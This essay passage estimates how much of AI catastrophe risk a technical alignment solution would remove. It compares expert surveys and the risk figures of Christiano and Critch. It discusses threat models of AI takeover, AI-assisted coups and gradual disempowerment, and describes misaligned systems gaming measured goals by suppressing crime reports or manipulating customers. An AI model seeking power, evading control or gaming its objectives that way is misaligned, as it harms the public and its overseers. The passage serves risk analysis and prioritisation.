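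Help from aligned AI must also reach many people. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within the range it can handle safely, so improving one developer's safety work is not enough. Defences against misuse, such as software fixes, must reach everyone at risk. Governments can be slow to adopt new tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models.

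The tools also serve whoever controls them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to quickly build strong tools for finding out what is true. A government could use them to get an honest assessment of a danger, but nobody could make it want one. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small group gain and keep power, and that a tool for making promises believable could do the same for threats.

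Negotiating tools are therefore most promising where everyone would gain from a deal and only mistrust or missing information prevents it, as with the 100 companies. A country that expects to win an arms race outright may not want a deal, however good its negotiator. Carlsmith also briefly mentions that even when help is widespread and well-meant, relying on AI systems that behave as intended may weaken people's understanding and control, which is how gradual disempowerment begins.

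### Trusted evidence of danger

A less demanding defence is that aligned AI need only convince people that a danger is real, and they would then deal with it themselves. The forum writer who wanted AI that cannot deceive relied on this argument when imagining a system that admits it would destroy humanity. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* gives a broader version, about a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that its abilities shoot ahead. AI advisers with good judgement might see that they were not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy for this to be safe, and might help people agree to pause.

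Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong records could bring rivals' expectations closer together. For example, the American and Chinese governments might each ask a forecaster they trusted about the next generation of AI. If both forecasters put the risk of losing control at 20 percent, each government would have reason to stop provided the other did, and would know that the other had the same reason. A pause could also delay some forms of misuse and structural harm, since the systems involved would not yet exist.

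Warnings from AI forecasters have a good chance of arriving in time, because a system may be able to recognise a danger before any system can cause it. The warnings also only need to reach the people who can order a pause. But a forecaster builds its record on questions that are soon settled, such as elections, and nobody can check its record on AI takeovers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trust might carry over from questions that people can verify to more controversial ones. That may be hardest when the person receiving a correct answer would lose a lot by acting on it.

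The evidence on whether people would listen is mixed. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Later work suggested that the conversations persuaded people mainly through facts and evidence. This is encouraging, but the participants did not have to give up a profitable company or a military advantage when they changed their minds.

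In an online discussion about aligned AI, one participant thought that the risk of leaks from some research on dangerous viruses far outweighs the benefits, yet governments allow the research and often fund it. This participant argued that more technical skill would not stop them, so an AI would have to persuade them. Another replied that the AI's owner would only need to ask it how best to prevent extinction and follow the answer, as most people who want to live would. The first answered that rich people and research agencies already employ very clever staff and hardly ever ask them this question. The second pointed to existing research on pandemics, climate change and nuclear war.

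Both have a point, since institutions pay for advice about catastrophes but often continue the dangerous activity anyway. The first participant also expected that if an AI proposed a worldwide persuasion campaign, its owner would refuse and choose a gentler option, even if the AI warned that this option would probably fail. Refusing could be wise, because an AI that could persuade the world of a truth could probably also persuade it of a falsehood.

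Forethought expects AI to have large effects on how people work out what to believe. AI could greatly improve their judgement, but it could also accidentally make the world harder to understand, or help people who want to mislead others. Feedback loops could strengthen either trend. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people surrounded by persuasive machines might become harder to persuade of anything, and that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty.

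Evidence of danger also deters only people who fear the outcome. Almost every leader would have a reason to stop if a reliable forecast showed that a rogue AI would kill everyone, but someone plotting an AI-assisted coup might be encouraged by a reliable forecast that it would succeed.

### Problems that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems to later AI. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster, there is little point in spending a fortune on the search now. They say much the same about nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, which they expect to arrive late. They object to leaving problems to later AI if those problems will arrive before superintelligence can help, or if people can solve them only by starting early.

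MacAskill and Moorhouse's most important example of a problem that may arrive early is seizure of power. Someone might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. Nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because whoever had seized power would control it. They expect this danger to come before AI takeover, since AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. If they are right, alignment could be solved in time to prevent AI takeover but too late to stop people from seizing power.

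Other problems may come later but need early action:

- **Precedents:** Early rules can last a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and countries may make major new ones by around 2027.
- **Delays:** Treaties and new institutions can take years to set up, and superintelligence might not shorten this much. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so those in charge when it arrives may have taken office long before.
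- **Uncertainty about who will win:** China and the United States might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. They could agree in advance that whoever built superintelligence first would share the benefits. Once one of them had won, it would have no such incentive.

The last case is especially difficult for the defence because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign a fair agreement, even though an aligned superintelligence could draft one in seconds.

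*Which questions can't we punt*, also from Forethought, argues for leaving more questions until later. It says AI may multiply humanity's capacity for research on AI strategy a hundredfold within about five years (with a range of 1.5 to 15 years). Most work done now on questions that will arise later, such as how to govern space, would then add very little. But it says people cannot put off working out which political checks and balances stop working once AI has a large role in society.

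A reader replied that if there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do the work in time, doing it now is worth about half as much as it would otherwise be, and if the chance is 90 percent, about a tenth as much. The reader thought it hard to be more than 90 percent confident for most problems, because outsiders might lack access to the best systems, a problem might come early, or AI might excel at engineering long before philosophy. The response was an analogy with people before the Industrial Revolution, who could safely have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space by the time anyone went to the moon.

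The analogy is convincing for problems that need only thought. Another reader noted that other kinds of preparation, such as monitoring and defence against biological threats, have unavoidable delays. An AI might design a better mask in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to make and distribute millions of them.

This dispute is about what to work on now, and the single-solution claim requires much less than 90 percent confidence that aligned AI would help in time. A 50 percent chance of such help is a poor reason to neglect a deadly problem, but it might be enough for one technical advance to remove most of the risk.

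### The effect on total risk

In the invented example, the imperfect solution leaves 136 catastrophes before any spillover, 108 of them from misuse or structural causes. The table shows the effect of different amounts of help from aligned AI.

| Effect of aligned AI on the other dangers | Catastrophes left | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 136 | 32% |
| Halves them, but only in the 72 futures saved from misalignment | 132 | 34% |
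| Removes them, but only in those 72 futures | 128 | 36% |
| Halves them in every future | 82 | 59% |
| Halves them in every future, after obedient AI has added ten misuse catastrophes | 87 | 57% |

If aligned AI helps only in the saved futures, it can prevent at most eight of the 108 other catastrophes. The other 100 happen in futures where misalignment would not have caused a catastrophe first. Coverage exceeds half only if aligned AI prevents more than a third of the 108, so it must help in those futures too.

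This makes the defence harder. In many of those futures, even without the solution, AI systems may already behave well enough to repair software and advise governments. The 100 catastrophes are then the ones that happen despite that help, and the solution gets credit only for what it adds. It might add a lot if it let people trust AI with work they would otherwise not give it, such as inspecting a rival's weapons. A defender has to believe both that aligned AI would prevent many other catastrophes and that much of this help would be missing without the solution.

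To estimate how much confidence that requires, suppose that help always works when all four conditions hold, and that each condition holds in 80 percent of the cases that meet the earlier ones. Aligned AI then prevents 41 percent of the other catastrophes, and coverage is 54 percent. If the figure is 70 percent for each condition, aligned AI prevents 24 percent and coverage is 45 percent. The dividing line is about 76 percent for each condition, or 79 percent if obedient AI adds the ten misuse catastrophes.

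How much aligned AI would have to prevent depends on how good the technical solution is and how large a danger misalignment was to begin with. If the solution worked perfectly and every developer used it, about 111 catastrophes would remain, and aligned AI would have to prevent only a tenth of them to bring the total prevented to half. If the solution were imperfect and misalignment came first in a quarter of the 200 catastrophes instead of half, aligned AI would have to prevent about 45 percent of the others to make up the difference.

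## Researchers' estimates of where the risk lies

In the invented example, misalignment comes first in half of the catastrophes. Few researchers have published an estimate that could replace this made-up share, because people who run surveys usually ask about the total risk from AI. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, which questions researchers who have published in leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of these researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. Someone who accepts the 5 percent estimate still cannot tell from it how much of the risk a solution to alignment would remove.

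### A survey that divided the risk

In 2021 Sam Clarke, who wrote the explanation of structural risk with Jess Whittlestone, published a survey with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett that did divide the risk by cause. They sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an option for anything else:

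- An AI system with the wrong goals quickly becomes superintelligent and takes control.
- Many AI systems seek influence for themselves and eventually take power.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people slowly lose the ability to pursue what they really value.
- AI leads to a war or makes one much worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. About three-quarters of them gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less, and every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. Clarke and his colleagues added up each person's figures for the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI. The median total was 50 percent, the same share as in the invented example.

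Medians need not add up to 100 percent, so averages are easier to work with. The average was at least 15 percent for each of the five scenarios and 25 percent for "other scenarios". Since the averages must add up to 100 percent, each of the five must have been close to 15. The three scenarios involving misaligned AI therefore make up about 45 percent of the total, and war and misuse together make up about 30 percent.

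The 45 percent includes the slow scenario, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals. For example, a police force's AI might reduce recorded crime by discouraging people from reporting crimes, and a company's AI might raise reported customer satisfaction by manipulating customers. These systems are misaligned in the sense that they do not pursue what people want. But if every company uses such systems because its rivals do, the risk is also structural, because fixing one system would hardly change the outcome.

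Moving this scenario to the structural category cuts the misalignment share from about 45 to 30 percent. A technical solution might still help in some of these cases. A company that wants satisfied customers would welcome an AI system that can tell satisfaction from a high score, but a company that profits from the high score would not.

The "other scenarios" add more uncertainty. Some respondents described theirs, and most of the descriptions did not match any published scenario. If all the "other scenarios" were misalignment, misalignment's share could be as high as 70 percent. The table applies the formula to the different shares, assuming a total risk of 20 percent and no spillover. The imperfect solution is the one from the invented example, which prevents 72 percent of misalignment catastrophes.

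| How to sort the survey's scenarios | Misalignment share | Coverage of a perfect solution | Coverage of the imperfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario is structural, and none of the "other" scenarios are misalignment | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| Slow scenario is misalignment, and none of the "other" scenarios are | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| Slow scenario and all "other" scenarios are misalignment | 70% | 65% | 47% |

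A perfect solution would remove half the risk only if misalignment's share were at least 56 percent. The share would reach that figure only if the slow scenario and nearly half of the "other scenarios" counted as misalignment.

The survey's definition of a catastrophe due to AI was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that had never built AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. Clarke and his colleagues had meant to include such cases, but admitted that their instructions were unclear and that respondents might have missed this. Respondents who included the nuclear war would have put it under war or "other scenarios", although solving alignment might have prevented it by making AGI safe enough to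 build.

Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine percent thought the scenario of a single superintelligent system was less likely than they had when they entered the field. Clarke and his colleagues suggested that these people might still find the scenario plausible but expect another catastrophe to happen first.

### Christiano's figures

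In 2023, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with 15 points from systems that people built and 7 from later systems that AI built. He put the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. He thought almost all the takeover risk fell within the same ten years, so roughly 24 of the 46 points come from something other than takeover.

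In 1,000 possible futures, then, AI takes over in 220, something else ruins another 240, and 540 turn out acceptably. Suppose a perfect method of alignment prevents all 220 takeovers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Of the 780 futures that had no takeover to begin with, 240 go wrong anyway, which is 31 percent.
2. If the 220 saved futures face the same later danger, 31 percent of them also go wrong, or about 68.
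3. The total is then 240 + 68 = 308, so the risk falls from 46 to about 31 percent.

Coverage by this method is about 33 percent, even though takeover accounts for nearly half of the original risk. The second step assumes that the saved futures go wrong from other causes as often as the rest do. If none of the saved futures went wrong, 240 others still would, and coverage would be 48 percent. If half of the saved futures went wrong, coverage would be 24 percent. Without help from aligned AI against the other dangers, a perfect solution therefore removes less than half of the risk, whatever share of the saved futures later goes wrong. Aligned AI would have to prevent about a quarter of the 308 remaining catastrophes to bring coverage up to half.

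The share of risk that preventing takeover would remove also depends on which outcome someone wants to avoid. Christiano put the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, with 11 points of it due to takeover. The other 9 points arise in the 78 percent of futures without a takeover, so if takeover never happened, the chance would be about 12 percent. By these estimates, preventing takeover would remove 42 percent of the risk that most people die, compared with 33 percent of the risk of a damaged future in general. Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt both think many takeovers would leave people alive. Greenblatt, who compared the five plans for misalignment, expects an AI takeover to kill about half of the people alive and puts the chance that it would cause extinction at about 25 percent.

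Christiano considered the danger of humanity "going crazy" after building AI to be roughly as large as the danger of takeover. This surprised one reader, who thought that reducing the first danger could be a great opportunity because so few people work on it. Someone replied that it might be much harder to influence, since people would already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour by then. That labour might also solve the problem, as defenders of the single-solution claim expect.

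Christiano warned readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. He said he might give 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next, and that the figures should be treated as having half a significant digit. Only the 15 percent figure related to his job. The calculation above is therefore much more exact than the beliefs behind it, but its main result does not need much precision. If about half the risk comes from something other than takeover, preventing takeover cannot remove much more than half.

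### Risk that people already expect to prevent

Christiano's 22 percent already accounts for the work he expects people to do to prevent takeover. In the discussion, he estimated that if nobody made that effort, systems built by people would have about a 50 percent chance of taking over, compared with 15 percent in his main estimate. He added that "no effort" was hard to define and might not be a coherent idea.

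This changes the result. In a world with no effort, AI takes over in at least 500 of 1,000 futures. If 31 percent of the other 500 go wrong for other reasons, about 654 futures go wrong in total. A perfect solution would again leave 308, so its coverage would be about 53 percent. The later danger is the same in both calculations, but the second counts more takeovers as prevented by the solution.

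A low estimate of misalignment risk can come from confidence in alignment research. Someone who is 90 percent sure that developers will solve alignment will attribute little of the remaining risk to misalignment, and will expect a guaranteed solution to reduce risk only a little. The same person might agree that misalignment would be by far the largest danger without any solution. Survey respondents rarely have to say whether their estimates account for the chance that developers will solve the problem. The lower estimate, which does, is the relevant one for deciding how much more to spend on alignment, because it counts only the risk that current efforts are likely to leave.

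Christiano's view has probably moved since 2023. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not give a probability or compare this risk with other dangers. If he still expected 31 percent of futures without takeover to go wrong, his estimate of takeover would have to double to about 44 percent for a perfect solution to remove half of the total risk.

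In 2023 he had said that someone confident that takeover was a real problem and hard to fix might reasonably double his figures. He had little sympathy at the time for that confidence, or for confidence that the problem was easy, because nobody knew, for example, whether systems would become deceptive or whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly.

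### Critch's figures

Andrew Critch, who expects automated industries to stop serving people, published a more pessimistic estimate in 2024, putting the chance of human extinction at 85 percent. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first few AGI systems, and the other 50 to humanity gradually handing over the Earth after surviving that stage. The two figures do not overlap, because he counted any extinction that began with an early loss of control in the 35 points, even if automated industry completed it.

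In Critch's estimate, out of every 1,000 futures, 350 end in early loss of control, 500 end in extinction through the gradual process, and people survive in 150. Preventing every early loss of control would expose those 350 futures to the gradual process. Of the 650 futures that already reach it, 500 end in extinction, or 77 percent. At that rate, 269 of the 350 would too, for a total of 769. The risk would fall from 85 to 77 percent, so coverage, the share of the risk removed, would be about 10 percent. Even if all 350 were safe from the gradual process, coverage would be only 41 percent.

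Removing a small share of the risk can still greatly improve the chance of survival. In this calculation, the chance rises from 15 to 23 percent, making humanity about one and a half times as likely to survive. Someone who accepted Critch's numbers would have good reason to want alignment solved, even though they would still expect extinction. To remove half of the original 85 percent risk of extinction, aligned AI would also have to prevent 45 percent of the remaining catastrophes.

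The remaining risk also depends on how early loss of control is prevented. Critch thought the best way to reduce early loss of control was regulation that allowed many uses of AI but firmly banned fully automated AI research. Such a ban might also slow the later automation of industry. If it did, the futures that avoided early loss of control would be safer than the calculation assumes. A training method that made AI obedient would not slow that automation, and companies might automate faster once they trusted their systems.

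This result is pessimistic almost entirely because it assigns 50 points to the later stage. One reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. If they usually managed to stop the process, and the figure were 5 points, total risk would be 40 percent. A perfect solution would cut that to about 8 percent, an 81 percent reduction. The chance of early loss of control is the same in both versions, so two people could agree about misalignment but disagree about whether solving it would make the world safe.

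### Estimates that put most of the risk in misalignment

Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's estimates gave similar figures for takeover but was more sceptical of the other dangers. This participant thought the world was "really robust" and that derailing it would take active effort. A misaligned AI might make that effort, since it would resist attempts to correct the damage. People who make a serious mistake but remain in control can still notice it and change course.

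The participant put the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20 percent, and thought that many people would live reasonably well in about half of takeovers. That suggests a takeover risk of 30 to 40 percent. As a rough calculation, if the takeover risk is 35 percent and everything else adds only 3 points, a perfect solution would cut the total from 38 to about 5 percent, a coverage of 88 percent. On these figures, the single-solution claim would be true by a wide margin if the solution worked and developers used it. The imperfect solution from the invented example would remove about 63 percent of the total.

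The world has recovered from wars, pandemics and bad governments, so it is reasonable to expect it to be robust while it remains much as it is now. That history would be a weaker guide if institutions no longer needed people, as predicted in the argument for gradual disempowerment.

Rob Bensinger also attributes most of the danger to misalignment. How he classifies catastrophes supports this view, because he counts a would-be dictator's failure to align an AGI as an accident. His reasoning is sound as a prediction of what will kill people if alignment remains unsolved. People can't use a superintelligence to rule the world if it doesn't obey them, so misalignment would cause a catastrophe before that kind of misuse became possible.

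Solving alignment would then expose people to the dictator. Suppose that one in five of the takeovers in the last calculation began as a coup that would have succeeded if the AI had been aligned. Of the 350 takeovers, 70 would become permanent dictatorships and the other 280 futures would be saved, although about 13 of these would later go wrong for other reasons. Adding the 30 catastrophes unrelated to takeover gives a total of 113. The risk would fall from 38 to about 11 percent, a coverage of 70 percent. The solution would still remove most of the risk if the other dangers are small.

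Another participant in the Christiano discussion put the chance of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at at least 95 percent if governance failed or hardly existed, because building powerful AI seemed somewhat easier than aligning it. This person expected safety to come mainly from radical changes in society, such as strong government intervention, because a technical solution would probably arrive too late. So someone can believe that misalignment causes nearly all the risk and still not expect a technical advance to remove it.

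The table compares these estimates. The comparison assumes that the solution is perfect, that every developer uses it, that it has no spillover effects, and that the futures it saves are like the others.

| Estimate | Total risk | Risk after a perfect solution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 85% | 77% | 10% |
| Christiano | 46% | 31% | 33% |
| Christiano, with his takeover risk doubled | 61% | 31% | 50% |
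| Christiano, if nobody tried to prevent takeover | 65% | 31% | 53% |
| Participant who doubts other dangers (assuming 35% for takeover and 3% for the rest) | 38% | 5% | 88% |

Coverage ranges from 10 to 88 percent mostly because researchers disagree about the later danger. Critch and the sceptical participant both put the risk of takeover or early loss of control at about 35 percent. But Critch thinks 77 percent of the futures that avoid this will still end in extinction, while the participant thinks very few will go badly wrong.

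Bensinger surveyed 44 people about existential risk from AI in 2021. Commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader who kept a database of such estimates found the answers notably higher than most others, including Toby Ord's and Joe Carlsmith's. The highest came from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers have long warned about misaligned superintelligence. The reader considered whether people give higher estimates anonymously, but three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower ones, so the difference may lie in who answered.

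### Estimates for separate risks

More recently, researchers have asked about many specific risks instead of dividing one total. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about the 24 subtopics in MIT's AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

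For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, then assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective measures. The table gives the averages for five of the risks.

| Risk | Carrying on as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
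| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk of extinction. A cyberattack might easily cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's future, while a misaligned AI that could kill a million people might be able to kill everyone. Misalignment's share of existential risk could therefore be much larger than its share in the table.

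The percentages cannot be turned into shares of one total. These five alone add up to about 95 percent, and there are 19 other risks. A single disaster could also count under several of them. For example, competition could lead a company to release a dangerous system that a terrorist then uses. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

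Comparing the two columns shows that practical measures roughly halve the estimated risk from misalignment and cut the risk from competition even more. This is some evidence against the idea that structural risks are the hardest to reduce. The estimated risk from concentration of power fell less, and one expert wrote that it would be difficult to reverse with technical measures alone. However, the experts had to imagine the measures themselves and could include laws as well as engineering, so the estimates don't show how much of the improvement they expected from technology.

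Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on an AI model could reduce many risks at once, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. But they think such safeguards cannot resolve dangers that come from market structure or from who receives the benefits of AI.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people from universities, AI companies and elsewhere about AI that automates AI research, a source of risk that does not fit any of the three main categories. Most considered it a serious risk, and many saw it as the main driver of AI risk. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify all the other risks, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this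 way.

If these researchers are right, slowing automated research would reduce accidents, misuse and structural harm together. Automated research would then be closer to the single cause that defenders of the single-solution claim are looking for, but the remedy would be restraint by companies and governments rather than a technical solution.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' forecasts of harms that people can measure. The experts expected losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be about 52 percent higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. They also gave a 5 percent chance that five or more of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. These forecasts have the advantage of being easier to check than estimates of extinction. But a rise in fraud is poor evidence about whether anyone will use AI to destroy humanity,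 and a forecaster who predicts fraud accurately may still misjudge that risk.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Nearly all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Clarke and his colleagues found far less agreement among researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since they all learned from similar texts, which include a great deal of writing about losing control of AI.

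### Who answered the surveys

People often take up AI safety because they believe that misaligned AI is dangerous, so a survey of them may overstate both the total risk and the part that comes from misalignment. Clarke and his colleagues also surveyed governance researchers, who may have been more inclined to worry about war and misuse. Of the people they contacted, 75 replied and 60 did not, so a modest change in the mix of respondents could have moved the result considerably.

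Saeri and colleagues faced a related problem, because experts estimated only the risks they knew about, such as cyberattacks or misalignment. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, all the figures may be too high, and differences between them may partly reflect which subjects attract the most worried people. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts have no track record as forecasters, and that specialists in other studies have often given much higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with such records.

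Larger surveys can still be skewed by who responds. One reader objected that only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Another calculated that if people worried about AI had been three times as likely to respond, the share of researchers who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome would be about 20 percent instead of 40. That reader thought such a strong effect implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI.

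Researchers outside AI safety may be more representative of the field, but they may also know less about the arguments. In one survey of AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. This idea is a main reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

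In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed people due to attend, and 59 allowed them to publish their answers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Respondents most strongly supported doing more about people using AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 in favour. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted to spend more.

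One attendee complained that the organisers had chosen people with largely the same outlook and had encouraged them to read essays arguing for work on AI-enabled coups. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the survey was partly a response to existing disagreements. The question was also about where additional money and staff would do the most good, so a respondent could believe that misalignment was the largest danger but want to spend the next dollar on coups because far fewer people were working on them. Another researcher who discussed the results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and called a takeover the main reason to expect mass deaths in that time.
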